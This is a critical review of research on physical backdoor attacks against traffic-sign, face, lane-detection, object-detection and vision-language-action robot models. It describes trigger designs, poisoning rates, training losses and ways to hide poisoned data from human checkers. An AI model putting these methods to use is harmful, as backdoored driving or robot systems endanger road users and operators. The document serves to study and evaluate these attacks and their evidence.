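Wu, Liu and colleagues, in *FRBAT* (2026), marked a traffic sign with fluorescent ink that is transparent in ordinary light but glows green under an ultraviolet lamp. An ordinary camera records the glow. To poison the training data, they used pasted patches instead of ink. They added faint green patches of varying shape to 5% of the images in collections of German, Belgian and Chinese signs and changed the labels of those images. When the test images also had pasted patches, the average attack success rate (ASR) was about 97% in each collection.

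The physical test used a sign on a tripod on a closed road, at distances of one to four metres and angles of up to 25 degrees to either side. In daylight the attack success rate was 90% to 100% at one and two metres, and beyond that the glow was too faint to test. At night it was 90% to 100% up to three metres and 50% to 100% at four. Every figure is a multiple of ten, which suggests about ten trials per position. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers four metres in less than a third of a second, so the test provides little evidence about attacks on normal traffic.

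The ink hides the trigger while the attacker waits. Someone could remove a sticker before the intended car arrives, but has no reason to clean a sign that looks normal. In a one-minute video, the network read the inked sign correctly with the lamp off and wrongly with it on. During the attack, the green patch is plainly visible, and someone has to be nearby with a lamp. Wu and colleagues claim that people can't see the inactive ink, but their evidence is photographs, not a test on observers. Someone inspecting the poisoned data could also notice the wrong labels.

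Yin, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor*, used temperature as the hidden condition. They attacked detectors that work with thermal infrared cameras, which record heat and can therefore see in the dark. Coloured patterns make poor triggers for these cameras because most of their detail disappears. The trigger was a signboard fitted with an electric heater that the attacker can switch on remotely, at a cost of less than five dollars. Yin and colleagues fitted a formula relating a pixel's brightness $p$, from 0 to 255, to the temperature $T$ of the object:

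$$p = 1.4221\times 10^{-4}\,T^4 - 15.476$$

With $T$ in degrees Celsius, this gives about 56 at 26.6 degrees and 245 at 36.8 degrees. A ten-degree change, invisible to people, turns the sign from dark grey to almost white in the thermal image.

Yin and colleagues trained a detector to miss a car, or to label it a person, when a trigger sign beside it was within a chosen temperature range. In digital tests, signs outside the range still triggered the attack more than half the time. They corrected this by adding training images in which the sign had the wrong temperature and the car kept its correct label. In tests filmed from a moving vehicle in a car park, the attack then succeeded 96% to 98% of the time inside the range and 6% to 9% of the time outside it.

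Another version affected every car within a set distance of the sign, and a hotter sign increased that distance. In a roadside test, the ASR was 94% to 98% for cars within the set distance and 5% to 7% for cars beyond it. These are strong results for the temperature switch, but the test images were frames from videos of a few scenes, and the sign and camera stayed still in the roadside test, so the results don't show how the backdoor would perform on another street. As with the ink, the training data contained wrong or missing labels.

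### Objects that suit the scene

The trigger can also be an object that people see but ignore, such as a traffic cone beside a road. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* (VSSC; Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) automated the search for such objects. A language model lists objects that would look natural in a set of pictures, an image generator adds one of them to each picture, and a model that can interpret images filters out unconvincing results. The generator varies the object's appearance and position, so the network trains on a kind of object instead of one fixed pattern.

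The triggers were a red flower or a harness for pictures of dogs, and nuts or a strawberry for pictures of food. Each was tested on 100 ordinary photographs containing the real object. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attack success rate was 59% to 68%, compared with 90% to 97% when the generator had also added the object to the test images. At a poisoning rate of 30%, the success rate with real objects rose to between 81% and 100%. On a system that compares faces, with 1% of the data poisoned, real green glasses worked 81% of the time and real bandanas 92%.

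Wang and colleagues tested their pictures on people. They mixed ten pictures of dogs in generated harnesses with ten of dogs in real ones, explained the attacks to 40 participants, and asked them to pick out the altered pictures. The participants were wrong 51.3% of the time, about what guessing would produce. For five attacks meant to be hard to see, the error rates were between 1% and 35%. This is good evidence that the generated harnesses look real, though it covers one trigger and ten altered pictures. The participants judged only the pictures, but the attack also changes the labels, so a person who knows dogs could still notice a different breed labelled "Maltese dog".

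*Natural Backdoor Datasets*, by Wenger and colleagues, uses objects already present in a dataset's pictures as triggers, so the attacker doesn't need to take new photographs or edit existing ones. In ImageNet, for example, chain-link fences appear with tigers, cougars and pickup trucks, and doormats appear with several breeds of dog. Wenger and colleagues kept a trigger only if it occurred with at least five classes, each with 50 or more pictures that included the trigger and 200 or more that didn't. Someone inspecting the pixels would find no sign of tampering, but the attacker still has to relabel pictures, so anyone comparing pictures with their labels would find many errors.

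*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses "natural backdoor" in another sense, to mean a weakness that works like a backdoor in a model nobody has poisoned. The paper reports 315 of these in 56 models downloaded from the internet. The volunteer whose sunglasses already resembled the target's eyeglasses is a similar case.

### Ordinary triggers and accidental activation

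Objects that attract no attention are usually common, so they also appear in pictures where no attacker placed them. Wenger and colleagues excluded eyes, hands, men and women as triggers for this reason, but they kept jeans, chairs and wheels, which are also common. Their average attack success rate of 68% is in effect also a rate of accidental activation, since the photographers hadn't put those objects there to fool a network. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, but an owner who tested the model on correctly labelled pictures with and without these objects would see the errors.

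The same applies to VSSC. Up to 30% of its photographs of real objects came from social media, posted by people with no connection to the attack. Wang and colleagues count it as a success when one of these photographs activates the backdoor, but in a deployed system an ordinary user could notice the unexplained mistake and report it.

Dao and colleagues measured accidental activation of their clean-label attack, which is meant to work only for the source. When other volunteers wore the trigger, the network identified them as the target 13.9% of the time for sunglasses and 12.5% for a fake beard. When the source wore similar objects instead, the rates were 0.7% for sunglasses and 50.8% for the beard. Changing the attack to penalise activation by other people cut their rates to 2.5% and 3.9%, but made almost no difference for similar objects. The change also requires photographs of those other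 people wearing the trigger. The researchers chose three similar objects for each trigger, so the 0.7% rate may not hold for other glasses.

Even a modest rate of accidental triggering can expose an attack on a busy system. Suppose a building's cameras check 10,000 people a day, one in 200 wears the trigger sunglasses, and the backdoor responds to 14% of those wearers. The system would give the same wrong name about seven times a day. A rarer object would cause fewer of these mistakes, but a guard would be more likely to notice and remember it.

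Fluorescent ink largely avoids this trade-off, because the sign looks ordinary until someone shines an ultraviolet lamp on it, which rarely happens by chance. Temperature is a less reliable trigger. Strong summer sun may warm a sign past 37 degrees, so a backdoor set for the cooler range may respond when nobody has used a heater. Yin and colleagues varied the temperature of their sign, but a car park also contains engines, sunlit metal and people, any of which might be warm enough to activate the backdoor.

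## What changes when the target is a driving system or an object detector?

An attacker who targets a face-recognition network only has to choose a wrong name, but driving systems produce more complicated outputs. A lane detector takes an image from the front camera and returns the lane boundaries, each as a list of points. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class, such as "car", and a confidence score. Gu and colleagues' attack on traffic signs targeted a detector but mainly changed the class of a box, so it was still close to an attack on a classifier.

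A lane detector outputs lane boundaries rather than a class label, so the attacker has to supply a complete wrong answer for every poisoned image, for example by redrawing a boundary so that it leads into the next lane. The usual clean-label methods don't help, because they change which class an image resembles. Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* that lane detectors also work in several ways, which makes the attack harder. Some decide for every pixel whether it lies on a boundary, some pick the likeliest position in each row of the image, some fit a curve, and some adjust a set of preset lines. An attacker who supplies the data may not know which kind the buyer will train, so the same poisoned images have to work on all of them.

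The camera also moves. As a vehicle approaches an object, the object looks larger and shifts position in the image, and the vehicle acts on a stream of frames instead of one photograph. A backdoor that activates in only one frame may have no effect on the steering.

### Two traffic cones

The trigger in Han and colleagues' attack is a pair of traffic cones placed close together in the next lane, near the boundary, with one upright and the other on its side. Cones are common on roads, but the researchers found no such arrangement in the traffic datasets they checked, so accidental activation should be rare.

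They inserted the cones into between 20 and 100 of the 3,626 training images in TuSimple, a public collection of highway scenes, and redrew a boundary in each so that it led to the left. Even 100 images are only 2.8% of the collection. To measure the effect, they compared the direction in which the lane really leads with the direction the model predicts. Let $P_s$ be the vehicle's position in the image, $P_g$ the middle of the lane's far end according to the correct annotation, and $P_t$ the same point according to the model. The rotation angle is

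$$\alpha = \arccos \frac{\overrightarrow{P_sP_g}\cdot\overrightarrow{P_sP_t}}{\|\overrightarrow{P_sP_g}\|\,\|\overrightarrow{P_sP_t}\|}$$

A successful backdoor keeps $\alpha$ near zero on clean images and makes it large when the cones are present. The table gives the average angle on 50 images with cones, for one lane detector of each kind. The last column averages over the different numbers of poisoned images.

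| Lane detector | How it finds lanes | Without a backdoor | With a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | Pixel by pixel | 1.2° | 23.1° |
| LaneATT | Preset lines | 0.9° | 25.7° |
| UltraFast | Row by row | 0.8° | 18.5° |
| PolyLaneNet | Fitted curve | 3.1° | 24.0° |

The cones barely affect a model without the backdoor, so the backdoor causes nearly all of the change. On clean images, models with and without the backdoor had almost identical angles. The amount of poison mattered little, and 20 poisoned images were enough to produce average angles of 16 to 25 degrees. These angles are measured in the image, where perspective distorts them, so they aren't the angles at which a vehicle would leave its lane.

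The rotation angles are better evidence than the paper's success rates. The introduction gives a rate of about 96% with less than 3% of the data poisoned, but the results don't show how this figure was calculated. In an appendix, Han and colleagues compute a conventional ASR, find it very low for every model, and reject it as misleading. This ASR counts all the boundaries in the picture, whereas the attack affects only the vehicle's own lane, and it depends on an arbitrary threshold.

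A person checking the data could notice badly drawn lanes, so Han and colleagues also devised a version that exploits image scaling to make the annotations look right. Lane detectors first shrink every picture to a fixed size, and common shrinking methods calculate each new pixel from only a few of the old ones. A picture can therefore look ordinary at full size and become a different picture when shrunk. The checker sees a right-hand bend with correct lines and no cones. The network trains on the shrunken picture, which shows a left-hand bend with cones but is still annotated as a right-hand bend.

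The average angles in this version were 21 to 35 degrees. For SCNN and UltraFast they were larger than with wrong annotations, and for LaneATT and PolyLaneNet they were somewhat smaller. The attacker has to anticipate the developer's shrinking method, though most of the 21 open-source lane detectors that Han and colleagues examined used one of two common methods. The disguise also fails if someone inspects the pictures after shrinking. Han and colleagues think that is unlikely, since shrinking and training usually run as one automatic process.

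### Mud that has no fixed shape

The cones work only in one arrangement and one place. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses mud as the trigger so that it would survive changes of view. The attack, BadLANE, scatters 900 brown pixels inside a square of 100 by 100 pixels, in a new irregular shape and at a random position in each poisoned image. Because the shape and position vary, the network learns to respond to a sufficient amount of brown. Dirt on the road or on the camera lens can then act as the trigger.

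Weather and lighting also change the trigger's colour. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained an image generator to produce triggers that already show the effects of sunlight, shadow, rain and snow, and used its output in most of the poisoned images. On LaneATT, replacing a fixed brown patch with shapeless mud raised the ASR under changes of view from 71% to 92%, while adding the generator raised the ASR under changes of weather and light from 83% to 93%.

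BadLANE can make lanes disappear, straighten, rotate or shift sideways. In the main experiment the attacker wanted every lane to shift by 60 pixels. Zhang and colleagues rejected the rotation angle for this purpose, because a larger angle doesn't mean that the model followed the attacker's line more closely. Their ASR is the share of points on the attacker's false lanes that the model reproduces to within 20 pixels:

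$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{points predicted within 20 pixels of the false lanes}}{\text{all points on the false lanes}}$$

They compared BadLANE with their own version of the cone attack, poisoning 10% of the TuSimple training images for each. The results for LaneATT follow.

| Test condition | Cones | BadLANE |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 94% |
| Trigger moved | 55% | 87% |
| Different viewpoint | 64% | 94% |
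| Different size | 93% | 93% |
| Sunlight | 51% | 92% |
| Shadow | 52% | 94% |
| Rain | 79% | 94% |
| Snow | 60% | 92% |

A score of 50% on this measure probably means the attack failed. On PolyLaneNet, a plain white square scored about 53% in every condition, including the one it was trained for, which suggests that it had no effect and that about half the points match even without a working attack. By that standard, moving the cones or putting them in sunlight disabled the attack almost completely. One of BadLANE's other results is uninformative for the same reason. When the aim was to straighten the lanes, every attack scored between 86% and 95%, presumably because most highway lanes are nearly straight already.

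The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the cone trigger, because Han and colleagues tied it to one position so that ordinary roadworks wouldn't activate the backdoor. BadLANE lacks that protection. Ten mud patterns absent from the training data activated its backdoor about as well as the trained ones, which helps an attacker who can't control the exact shape of a splash. But ordinary mud could also activate the backdoor on any wet road, giving an owner many chances to notice it.

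### Real cones on closed roads

Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, tried to make the trigger both harder to notice and more effective. Their method, DBALD, first finds where in the picture the lane detector is most sensitive. If $L$ is the model's loss and $x_{i,j,k}$ is the value of colour channel $k$ at pixel $(i,j)$, the sensitivity of that pixel is

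$$M(i,j) = \sum_k \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{i,j,k}}\right|$$

A high value means that a small change to the pixel has a large effect on the loss. DBALD picks the most sensitive patch of road, and an image generator then adds a cone or mud there while preserving the lane markings and surroundings. Choosing the position this way instead of at random raised the ASR for shifted lanes from 69% to 74% on LaneATT. Unlike Han and colleagues' attacker, DBALD's attacker needs to know which lane detector the victim will use, although positions chosen for one model also worked fairly well on another.

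How much BadLANE and DBALD improve on the cone attack depends on the roads. On TuSimple's highways, all three attacks scored between 90% and 92% for shifted lanes on LaneATT. On CULane, a larger collection that includes busy city streets, Liao and colleagues measured 64% for the cone attack, 54% for BadLANE and 74% for DBALD. BadLANE's advantage over the cones didn't carry over to CULane, at least in a rival team's version of BadLANE.

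For a physical test, Liao and colleagues put two types of real cone on four closed roads and took 100 photographs by day and night. The ASR was 57%, compared with about 74% for painted cones in ordinary conditions on CULane. Adding simulated rain, blur or obstructions to the photographs lowered it to between 45% and 49%. On a separate set of 50 photographs of real mud, the ASR was 62%.

Liao and colleagues attribute the gap to not retraining the model on pictures from the new setting. This is plausible, because the network had trained on CULane's streets with cones from an image generator, and the test changed the roads, the cones and their positions all at once. The attacks that work best in front of a camera, such as those on faces, usually train on varied or distorted triggers. The physical test shows that painting cones realistically into the training images doesn't replace that variety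 on its own.

The gap may be wider than the two percentages show. Under the paper's definition, which is the same as Zhang and colleagues', 57% is a share of lane points, not photographs. Two weak attacks scored about 47% for shifted lanes in the simulated test. If an inactive trigger scores roughly the same, the backdoor's contribution fell from about 27 percentage points in simulation to about 10 on the closed roads. That baseline is uncertain, because DBALD scored only 32% with a very small trigger. Running a model without the backdoor on the same 100 photographs would measure the baseline directly, but Liao and colleagues don't report doing so.

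### Wrong, missing and invented objects

A backdoored object detector can put the wrong class on a real object, fail to report a real object, or report a nonexistent one. On a road, missing a pedestrian could mean that the vehicle doesn't brake, and reporting one that isn't there could make it brake unnecessarily. Calling a van a car might change very little.

Making a detector miss an object requires a different kind of poisoned data. In *Dangerous Cloak*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) filmed volunteers in T-shirts and drew a box around everyone except the person wearing the trigger, a blue shirt with a cartoon bear that cost about $3.50 online. They still drew boxes around people wearing the same bear on shirts of other colours, so the network had to learn the combination of bear and colour. Making a person disappear is harder than changing a label because a detector proposes many overlapping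 boxes for each object, and the backdoor has to suppress all of them.

Ma and colleagues tested the attack on 19 videos, about 11,800 frames, with changes of distance, angle, lighting and crowding. For three detectors that find and classify objects in one step, the average ASR was above 98% in nearly all of the six general settings. A fourth, Faster R-CNN, first proposes regions and then classifies them. Poisoned data alone did not create a backdoor in it, but an attacker who also controlled the training reached an ASR of up to 94%. Distance and lighting had the most influence, because they determine how clearly the camera records the bear. These results are better than those of any lane attack that used real objects. However, frames from the same video are nearly identical, and one particular shirt is easier to learn as a trigger than mud in general.

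*DETOUR*, the attack that uses a coffee mug, covers all three kinds of mistake and concentrates on where the trigger appears. Its target is DETR, a detector that uses a transformer, a design that lets every part of the picture influence every other part. Two measures describe how well the model works. The first is the overlap between a predicted box $B_p$ and the true box $B_t$:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(B_p \cap B_t)}{\text{area}(B_p \cup B_t)}$$

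An object detector's prediction counts as correct if the class is right and the overlap between the predicted and real boxes exceeds a threshold, usually 50%. Mean average precision (mAP) replaces clean accuracy. It combines the share of predicted boxes that are correct with the share of real objects that the model finds, and averages the result over all classes.

The meaning of the ASR depends on the aim. To succeed with a wrong class, the attack needs to change at least one object in the picture. To make a class disappear, it has to hide every object of that class. *DETOUR* adds a measure called the trigger radiating effect (TRE), which is the average of the ASRs with the trigger at $n$ different positions:

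$$\text{TRE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{ASR}_i$$

The positions are spaced 50 pixels apart in a grid across the picture. An attack that works only in one corner can have a perfect ASR there and a TRE near zero. The next table compares *DETOUR* with the original BadNets method, which always puts its trigger in the top left corner during training.

| Aim | BadNets, corner (ASR) | BadNets, all positions (TRE) | DETOUR, corner (ASR) | DETOUR, all positions (TRE) |
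|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every object becomes "person" | 85% | 4% | 85% | 83% |
| Every class changes to the next on the list | 85% | 7% | 83% | 79% |
| One chosen class disappears | 100% | 10% | 100% | 99% |
| All objects disappear | 97% | 16% | 98% | 91% |
| Invented objects of a chosen class | 100% | 27% | 100% | 100% |
| Invented objects of random classes | 100% | 58% | 100% | 97% |

On average, *DETOUR* raised the TRE from 21% to 91%. Its summary also claims a gain of about 37 percentage points in ordinary ASR, but that is relative to the average of three older attacks, two of which did badly with small triggers. BadNets alone matched *DETOUR* when the trigger was in the corner. *DETOUR*'s improvement is that its trigger works in more positions, because the mug was placed at many positions, sizes and viewing angles during training. In a preliminary experiment with an abstract patch, alternating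 between just two positions raised the TRE from 6% to as much as 47%.

The mAP fell by about two points on average, from 72%, but it fell to 64% for invented objects of random classes. The attacker also needs far more control than Han and colleagues' data supplier. *DETOUR* poisoned 30% of the images to change classes and 70% to make objects disappear, which is realistic only for someone who trains and publishes the model. Above all, the researchers digitally pasted real photographs of the mug into the test pictures, so the experiments show that the backdoor tolerates changes in position, size and angle, but they don't show that it works when a camera films a mug on a table.

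### From a wrong detection to a wrong movement

A vehicle rarely acts on a single frame. Software called a tracker links detections over time and keeps an object in memory for a while when the detector misses it. A planner then chooses a path, and a controller turns the path into steering and braking. An error has to persist through all of these steps before it affects anyone on the road.

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether adversarial patches on stop signs would make a simulated vehicle run them. These patches are not backdoors, but the steps after detection are the same. The researchers filmed printed signs at distances of 4 to 45 metres, recorded how often each detector missed them, and reproduced those rates in a driving simulator. The most effective patch hid the sign in 71% of frames. The simulated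 vehicle never ran a stop sign with any of the five combinations of patch and detector, at tested speeds from 25 to 35 miles per hour.

The result is due to the tracker. Suppose it drops an object after $R$ frames in a row without a detection, and the detector misses each frame independently with probability $p$. The chance that $R$ given frames in a row contain no detection is $p^R$. With $p = 0.71$, this is about 13% for $R = 6$ and about one in a million for $R = 40$. Both values of $R$ are among those Wang and colleagues used. With $p = 0.99$ and $R = 40$, the chance is 67%. Real misses tend to cluster, which raises these chances, but an increase in ASR from 70% to 99% clearly matters much more for a vehicle than it appears to in a table.

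The patches worked best at long range, and the detector recovered before the vehicle had to brake. At 30 miles per hour the vehicle needed about 15 metres to stop, and at 15 to 20 metres one of the detectors still found the sign in 90% of frames. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the patches for the distances where missing the sign would keep the vehicle from stopping in time, the rate of violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average. An attacker can therefore plan for the tracker, so it isn't a dependable defence.

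Other experiments support this. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) used a detector that combines a camera with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and a tracker that drops undetected objects after one second. The researchers tuned the system until random errors typical of the detector caused no collisions in 100 trials per scenario. A search algorithm still found harmful errors for two planners in various city and highway scenes. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that even brief errors can make a tracker lose an object and cause wrong predictions of its movement, depending on the vehicle's tracker and prediction software.

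Among the backdoor attacks, the T-shirt attack looks the most dangerous by this reasoning, because it hid the wearer in almost every frame of most videos, which would leave a tracker with few detections to work from. But Ma and colleagues did not test it on a vehicle, and lidar might still detect a person the camera system misses. The lane and T-shirt experiments all relied on camera images, so they provide no evidence about vehicles that check one sensor against another.

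Two of the lane studies observed a vehicle's movement. Han and colleagues ran their backdoored models on a Baidu Apollo test vehicle and a smaller unmanned ground vehicle, in a car park and on an ordinary road. In one demonstration, the smaller vehicle mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one, turned left and hit the trees beside the road. This shows that the error can change how a vehicle steers, but Han and colleagues don't report how many times they tried.

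Zhang and colleagues put a model with the BadLANE backdoor on a JetBot, a small robot car, and drove it along a straight indoor track at one kilometre an hour. They counted the attack as successful if the car left its lane. Each figure below comes from 20 runs.

| Camera and lighting | Clean track and lens | Mud stickers on the track | Dirt on the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level camera, normal light | 5% | 95% | 85% |
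| Camera tilted down 30 degrees | 5% | 90% | 85% |
| Level camera, bright light | 10% | 90% | 75% |

The difference between the first column and the other two is far too large to be chance. But all 180 runs used the backdoored model. A car using a lane detector without the backdoor might also leave the lane when the lens is dirty, so the test doesn't show how much of the 75% to 85% comes from the backdoor. The car also used a simple control program to follow the detected lanes. A road vehicle could check them against a map, its own recent path or other sensors, and it would cover the length of the trigger in a fraction of the time.

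Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Crash* that a vehicle which constantly replans may return to its route after a single error, so an attacker must keep influencing it to stay in control. They showed adversarial patches on a screen carried by the vehicle in front, changed the patches according to how the victim responded, and diverted the victim to a chosen destination on 34 of 39 simulated routes. A pair of cones used as a trigger can't adapt to the vehicle's responses, and the vehicle soon passes the cones.

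A backdoor trigger can last longer if it is an event instead of an object. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), the trigger is a particular pattern of movement by several nearby vehicles. The attack targeted five driving agents that learn from recorded driving and have no separate stages for detection and planning. The researchers also trained the agents on similar patterns that should not activate the backdoor, so that ordinary traffic would be less likely to set it off.

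## What changes when the model controls a robot?

A vision-language-action (VLA) model combines the jobs that a detector, a planner and a controller do separately in a vehicle. It takes a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs the next movement. For a typical robot arm, the movement is seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation, and one that opens or closes the gripper. The arm moves, the camera takes another picture and the model runs again, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. Developers train the model on demonstrations, usually recordings of people operating the arm by remote control.

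Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *State Backdoor*, write this loop as

$$a_t = \pi(I_t,\, \ell,\, s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = F(s_t,\, a_t)$$

where $I_t$ is the image at step $t$, $\ell$ the instruction, $s_t$ the state of the arm's joints, $\pi$ the model, $a_t$ the movement, and $F$ the physics that determines where the arm ends up. Each movement changes the next input, so errors can build up. If a backdoor shifts every movement one millimetre to the left, the hand is five centimetres off after 50 steps, enough for the gripper to close on air beside a cup. The loop can also correct mistakes, because the next picture shows the hand in the wrong place. But the demonstrations mostly show tasks going well, so the further the hand strays, the less the model has learned about how to bring it back.

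Most of the experiments use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Its four suites have ten tasks each. Spatial varies the layout, Object varies the objects, Goal varies the aim, and Long has tasks with more steps.

### Task failure and chosen actions

An attacker may want the robot to fail at its task, or to carry out a particular sequence of actions instead. *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors while a robot is running, compares three attacks on one simulated task, in which the robot must put alphabet soup and tomato sauce in a basket. With the BadVLA backdoor, the arm moves away from the objects. With GoBA, it picks up and carries a "toxic box" instead of the food. With DropVLA, it approaches the right object, but then the gripper opens.

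It is easier for an attacker to make a robot fail at its task than to make it carry out a chosen sequence of actions. Almost any wrong movement can cause failure, and one is often enough, whereas every stage of a chosen sequence has to succeed. If the robot completes each of five stages 90% of the time, it completes the whole sequence only 59% of the time. Huang, Chen and colleagues measured both outcomes for GoBA in one simulated setting in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026). With the trigger present, the robot failed at its own task in 94% of runs but completed the attacker's task in only 36%.

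A chosen sequence is also harder to learn, because a few poisoned demonstrations have to teach every stage. Huang and colleagues found that in ordinary training on mixed data, the gradients from clean and poisoned demonstrations conflicted 68% of the time, so a step towards one goal was partly a step away from the other. Since most of the data is clean, training usually favours the clean task over the backdoor.

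Measuring task failure looks simple, because the simulator already checks whether the robot completed its instruction. However, robots also fail without a backdoor. With the trigger object in view, the original OpenVLA, a widely used open model, failed 32% of Huang and colleagues' tasks, and 56% of those in the Long suite. *BadVLA* (2025) corrects for this. Let $S$ be the backdoored model's success rate at its own task and $S^0$ that of the model without the backdoor. Up to a maximum of 100%,

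$$\text{ASR} = \left(1-\frac{S_{\text{trigger}}}{S^0_{\text{trigger}}}\right)\frac{S_{\text{clean}}}{S^0_{\text{clean}}}$$

The first factor compares the two models with the trigger present, which removes the baseline trigger effect. The second lowers the score if the backdoor has damaged normal performance. Most other studies count every failure as a success for the attack.

When an attack aims to make the robot carry out a chosen sequence of actions, researchers have to write their own test of whether the robot completed it. Some tests require the robot to reproduce a set sequence of movements, while Huang and colleagues require an object to end up resting stably on a plate. A robot without the backdoor almost never completes such a sequence by accident, so the result needs little correction for chance.

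### Training the trigger separately from the task

*BadVLA* aims only at task failure, and its attacker controls the training, as a dishonest training service would. The attack divides the model into a perception module, which turns the input into features, and the parts that turn features into movements. In the first stage, the attacker keeps a frozen copy of the original model, $f_{\text{ref}}$, and trains the perception module with the loss

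$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|f(x_i)-f_{\text{ref}}(x_i)\|^2 \;-\; \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|f(T(x_i))-f(x_i)\|^2$$

The first term keeps the features of clean inputs close to the original ones. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, pushes the features of triggered inputs away from them. In the second stage, the attacker freezes the perception module and trains the rest of the model on clean demonstrations only. Those parts aren't trained on the features that the trigger produces, so they respond with incoherent movements, and the attacker doesn't need to demonstrate any wrong behaviour.

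The cosine similarity between clean and triggered features fell from 0.98 to 0.21 after the first stage. The average attack success rate was about 1% without the second term of the loss. When the first term was removed instead, the model completed 74% of its clean tasks, compared with 96% for the full method.

In tests of OpenVLA versions on LIBERO, the average attack success rate was 98% when the trigger was a block of pixels or a red mug, and 96% when it was a red stick. Success on clean tasks stayed between 93% and 100%. In the recorded paths, the arm starts normally, drifts, and then misses its grasp. The mug and stick were simulated objects, so these results do not show how the backdoor responds to images from a real camera.

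*BadVLA* also reports that ordinary data poisoning fails completely, leaving a model that can't do any task. This seems to be because its poisoned data paired the trigger with random movements. Guo and colleagues compared random movements with reversed versions of the correct ones. With random movements, the model completed 69% to 79% of its clean tasks and the trigger caused failure 68% to 76% of the time. With reversed movements, both figures were around 90%, because the model can learn the pattern they follow, whereas random movements mostly add noise.

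### Pairing an object with a phrase

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, tested existing attacks under common conditions and found that nearly all of them made the robot fail or stop. They therefore designed BackdoorVLA to make the robot perform a sequence of movements the attacker chooses. The trigger combines a popcorn container in the scene with the word "magic" in the instruction. In 4% of the training demonstrations, they added both and replaced the recorded movements with those of another task. The attacker can plant the backdoor just by supplying data, but has to alter the user's instruction to trigger it.

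The next table gives the share of simulated runs with the trigger in which the robot carried out the attacker's sequence. SpatialVLA and π0-fast are two other open VLA models.

| Suite | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 100% | 88% | 57% |
| Spatial | 90% | 53% | 82% |
| Goal | 92% | 44% | 10% |
| Long | 19% | 21% | 44% |
| Average | 75% | 52% | 48% |

The overall average is 58%. In the same simulations, BadVLA with a red mug made the robot fail at least 98% of the time on average with each model. The gap is partly due to the different measures. Even without the trigger, SpatialVLA with the BackdoorVLA backdoor completed only 19% of its Long tasks, so a high failure rate on those tasks is weak evidence that an attack works. Still, BackdoorVLA's results in the Long suite suggest that a few poisoned demonstrations can't reliably teach a model a long sequence.

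Combining the two triggers didn't make the attack stronger. The phrase alone worked 67% of the time and the object alone 46%. The gap between them was largest for OpenVLA in the Goal suite, where the phrase worked 100% of the time and the object 5%, probably because those tasks differ mainly in their instructions, so the model has to rely on them. A better reason to combine the triggers may be that the pair is less likely to occur by accident than either one alone.

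Huang and colleagues retested BackdoorVLA and GoBA with only 1% of the demonstrations poisoned, and recorded how far the robot got through five stages: approaching the trigger object, grasping it, lifting it, releasing it and placing it stably. The robot almost always approached the object. With GoBA, the share of runs still succeeding then fell by 50 percentage points between lifting and release, and with BackdoorVLA it fell by 45 points between release and stable placement. The poisoned demonstrations had therefore trained the robot to go for the trigger object, but not to complete the later stages reliably.

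Their own attack requires control of the training. It first adjusts the trigger object's surface, size and position until the unmodified model attends to it and tends towards the attacker's movements. It then trains two small sets of extra weights, one updated only by clean demonstrations and the other only by poisoned ones, and merges both into the model. At 1% poisoning, the robot completed the attacker's task in 78% of simulated runs, compared with about 16% for the better of the two older attacks. For one model, the rate fell from 86% to 20% when the training was the same but the trigger was not adjusted.

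The comparison probably exaggerates the improvement over BackdoorVLA. Huang and colleagues measured an 11% success rate for BackdoorVLA on OpenVLA, whereas Li and colleagues reported 61% with 2% of the demonstrations poisoned. Huang and colleagues poisoned half that share, but this may not explain the whole difference, because the two studies also used different target tasks and different tests of completion.

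### States of the scene or the robot

A mug or a popcorn container is an extra object that someone might notice. An, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FlowHijack*, used the condition of objects that belong in the scene, such as an overturned cup or an open drawer, and ordinary background items such as a potted plant. Their target was π0, a model that starts with random numbers and gradually refines them into a short run of smooth movements, $A$:

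$$\frac{dA}{d\tau} = v(A,\, o,\, \tau), \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1$$

Here $o$ is what the model observes, $\tau$ measures progress from noise to finished movement, and $v$ is the refinement direction the network has learned. FlowHijack trains the network to follow a wrong direction early in the process, up to $\tau = 0.4$. In one version, the wrong movement equals the correct one plus a small constant offset, so the arm moves naturally but misses. Another loss term keeps the arm's speed normal. A shorter window weakened the attack. In the Goal suite, the ASR was 24% when the window ended at $\tau = 0.1$, 57% at 0.2 and 100% at 0.4.

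An and colleagues poisoned 10% of the demonstrations. The table shows how often tasks failed with the trigger present, for the version with the offset and for their adaptation of BadVLA to π0.

| Trigger | Attack | Long | Goal | Object | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White block of pixels | BadVLA | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| White block of pixels | FlowHijack | 87% | 93% | 96% | 91% |
| State of an object | BadVLA | 62% | 11% | 69% | 13% |
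| State of an object | FlowHijack | 64% | 100% | 73% | 91% |
| Background item | BadVLA | 67% | 12% | 71% | 15% |
| Background item | FlowHijack | 89% | 100% | 67% | 100% |

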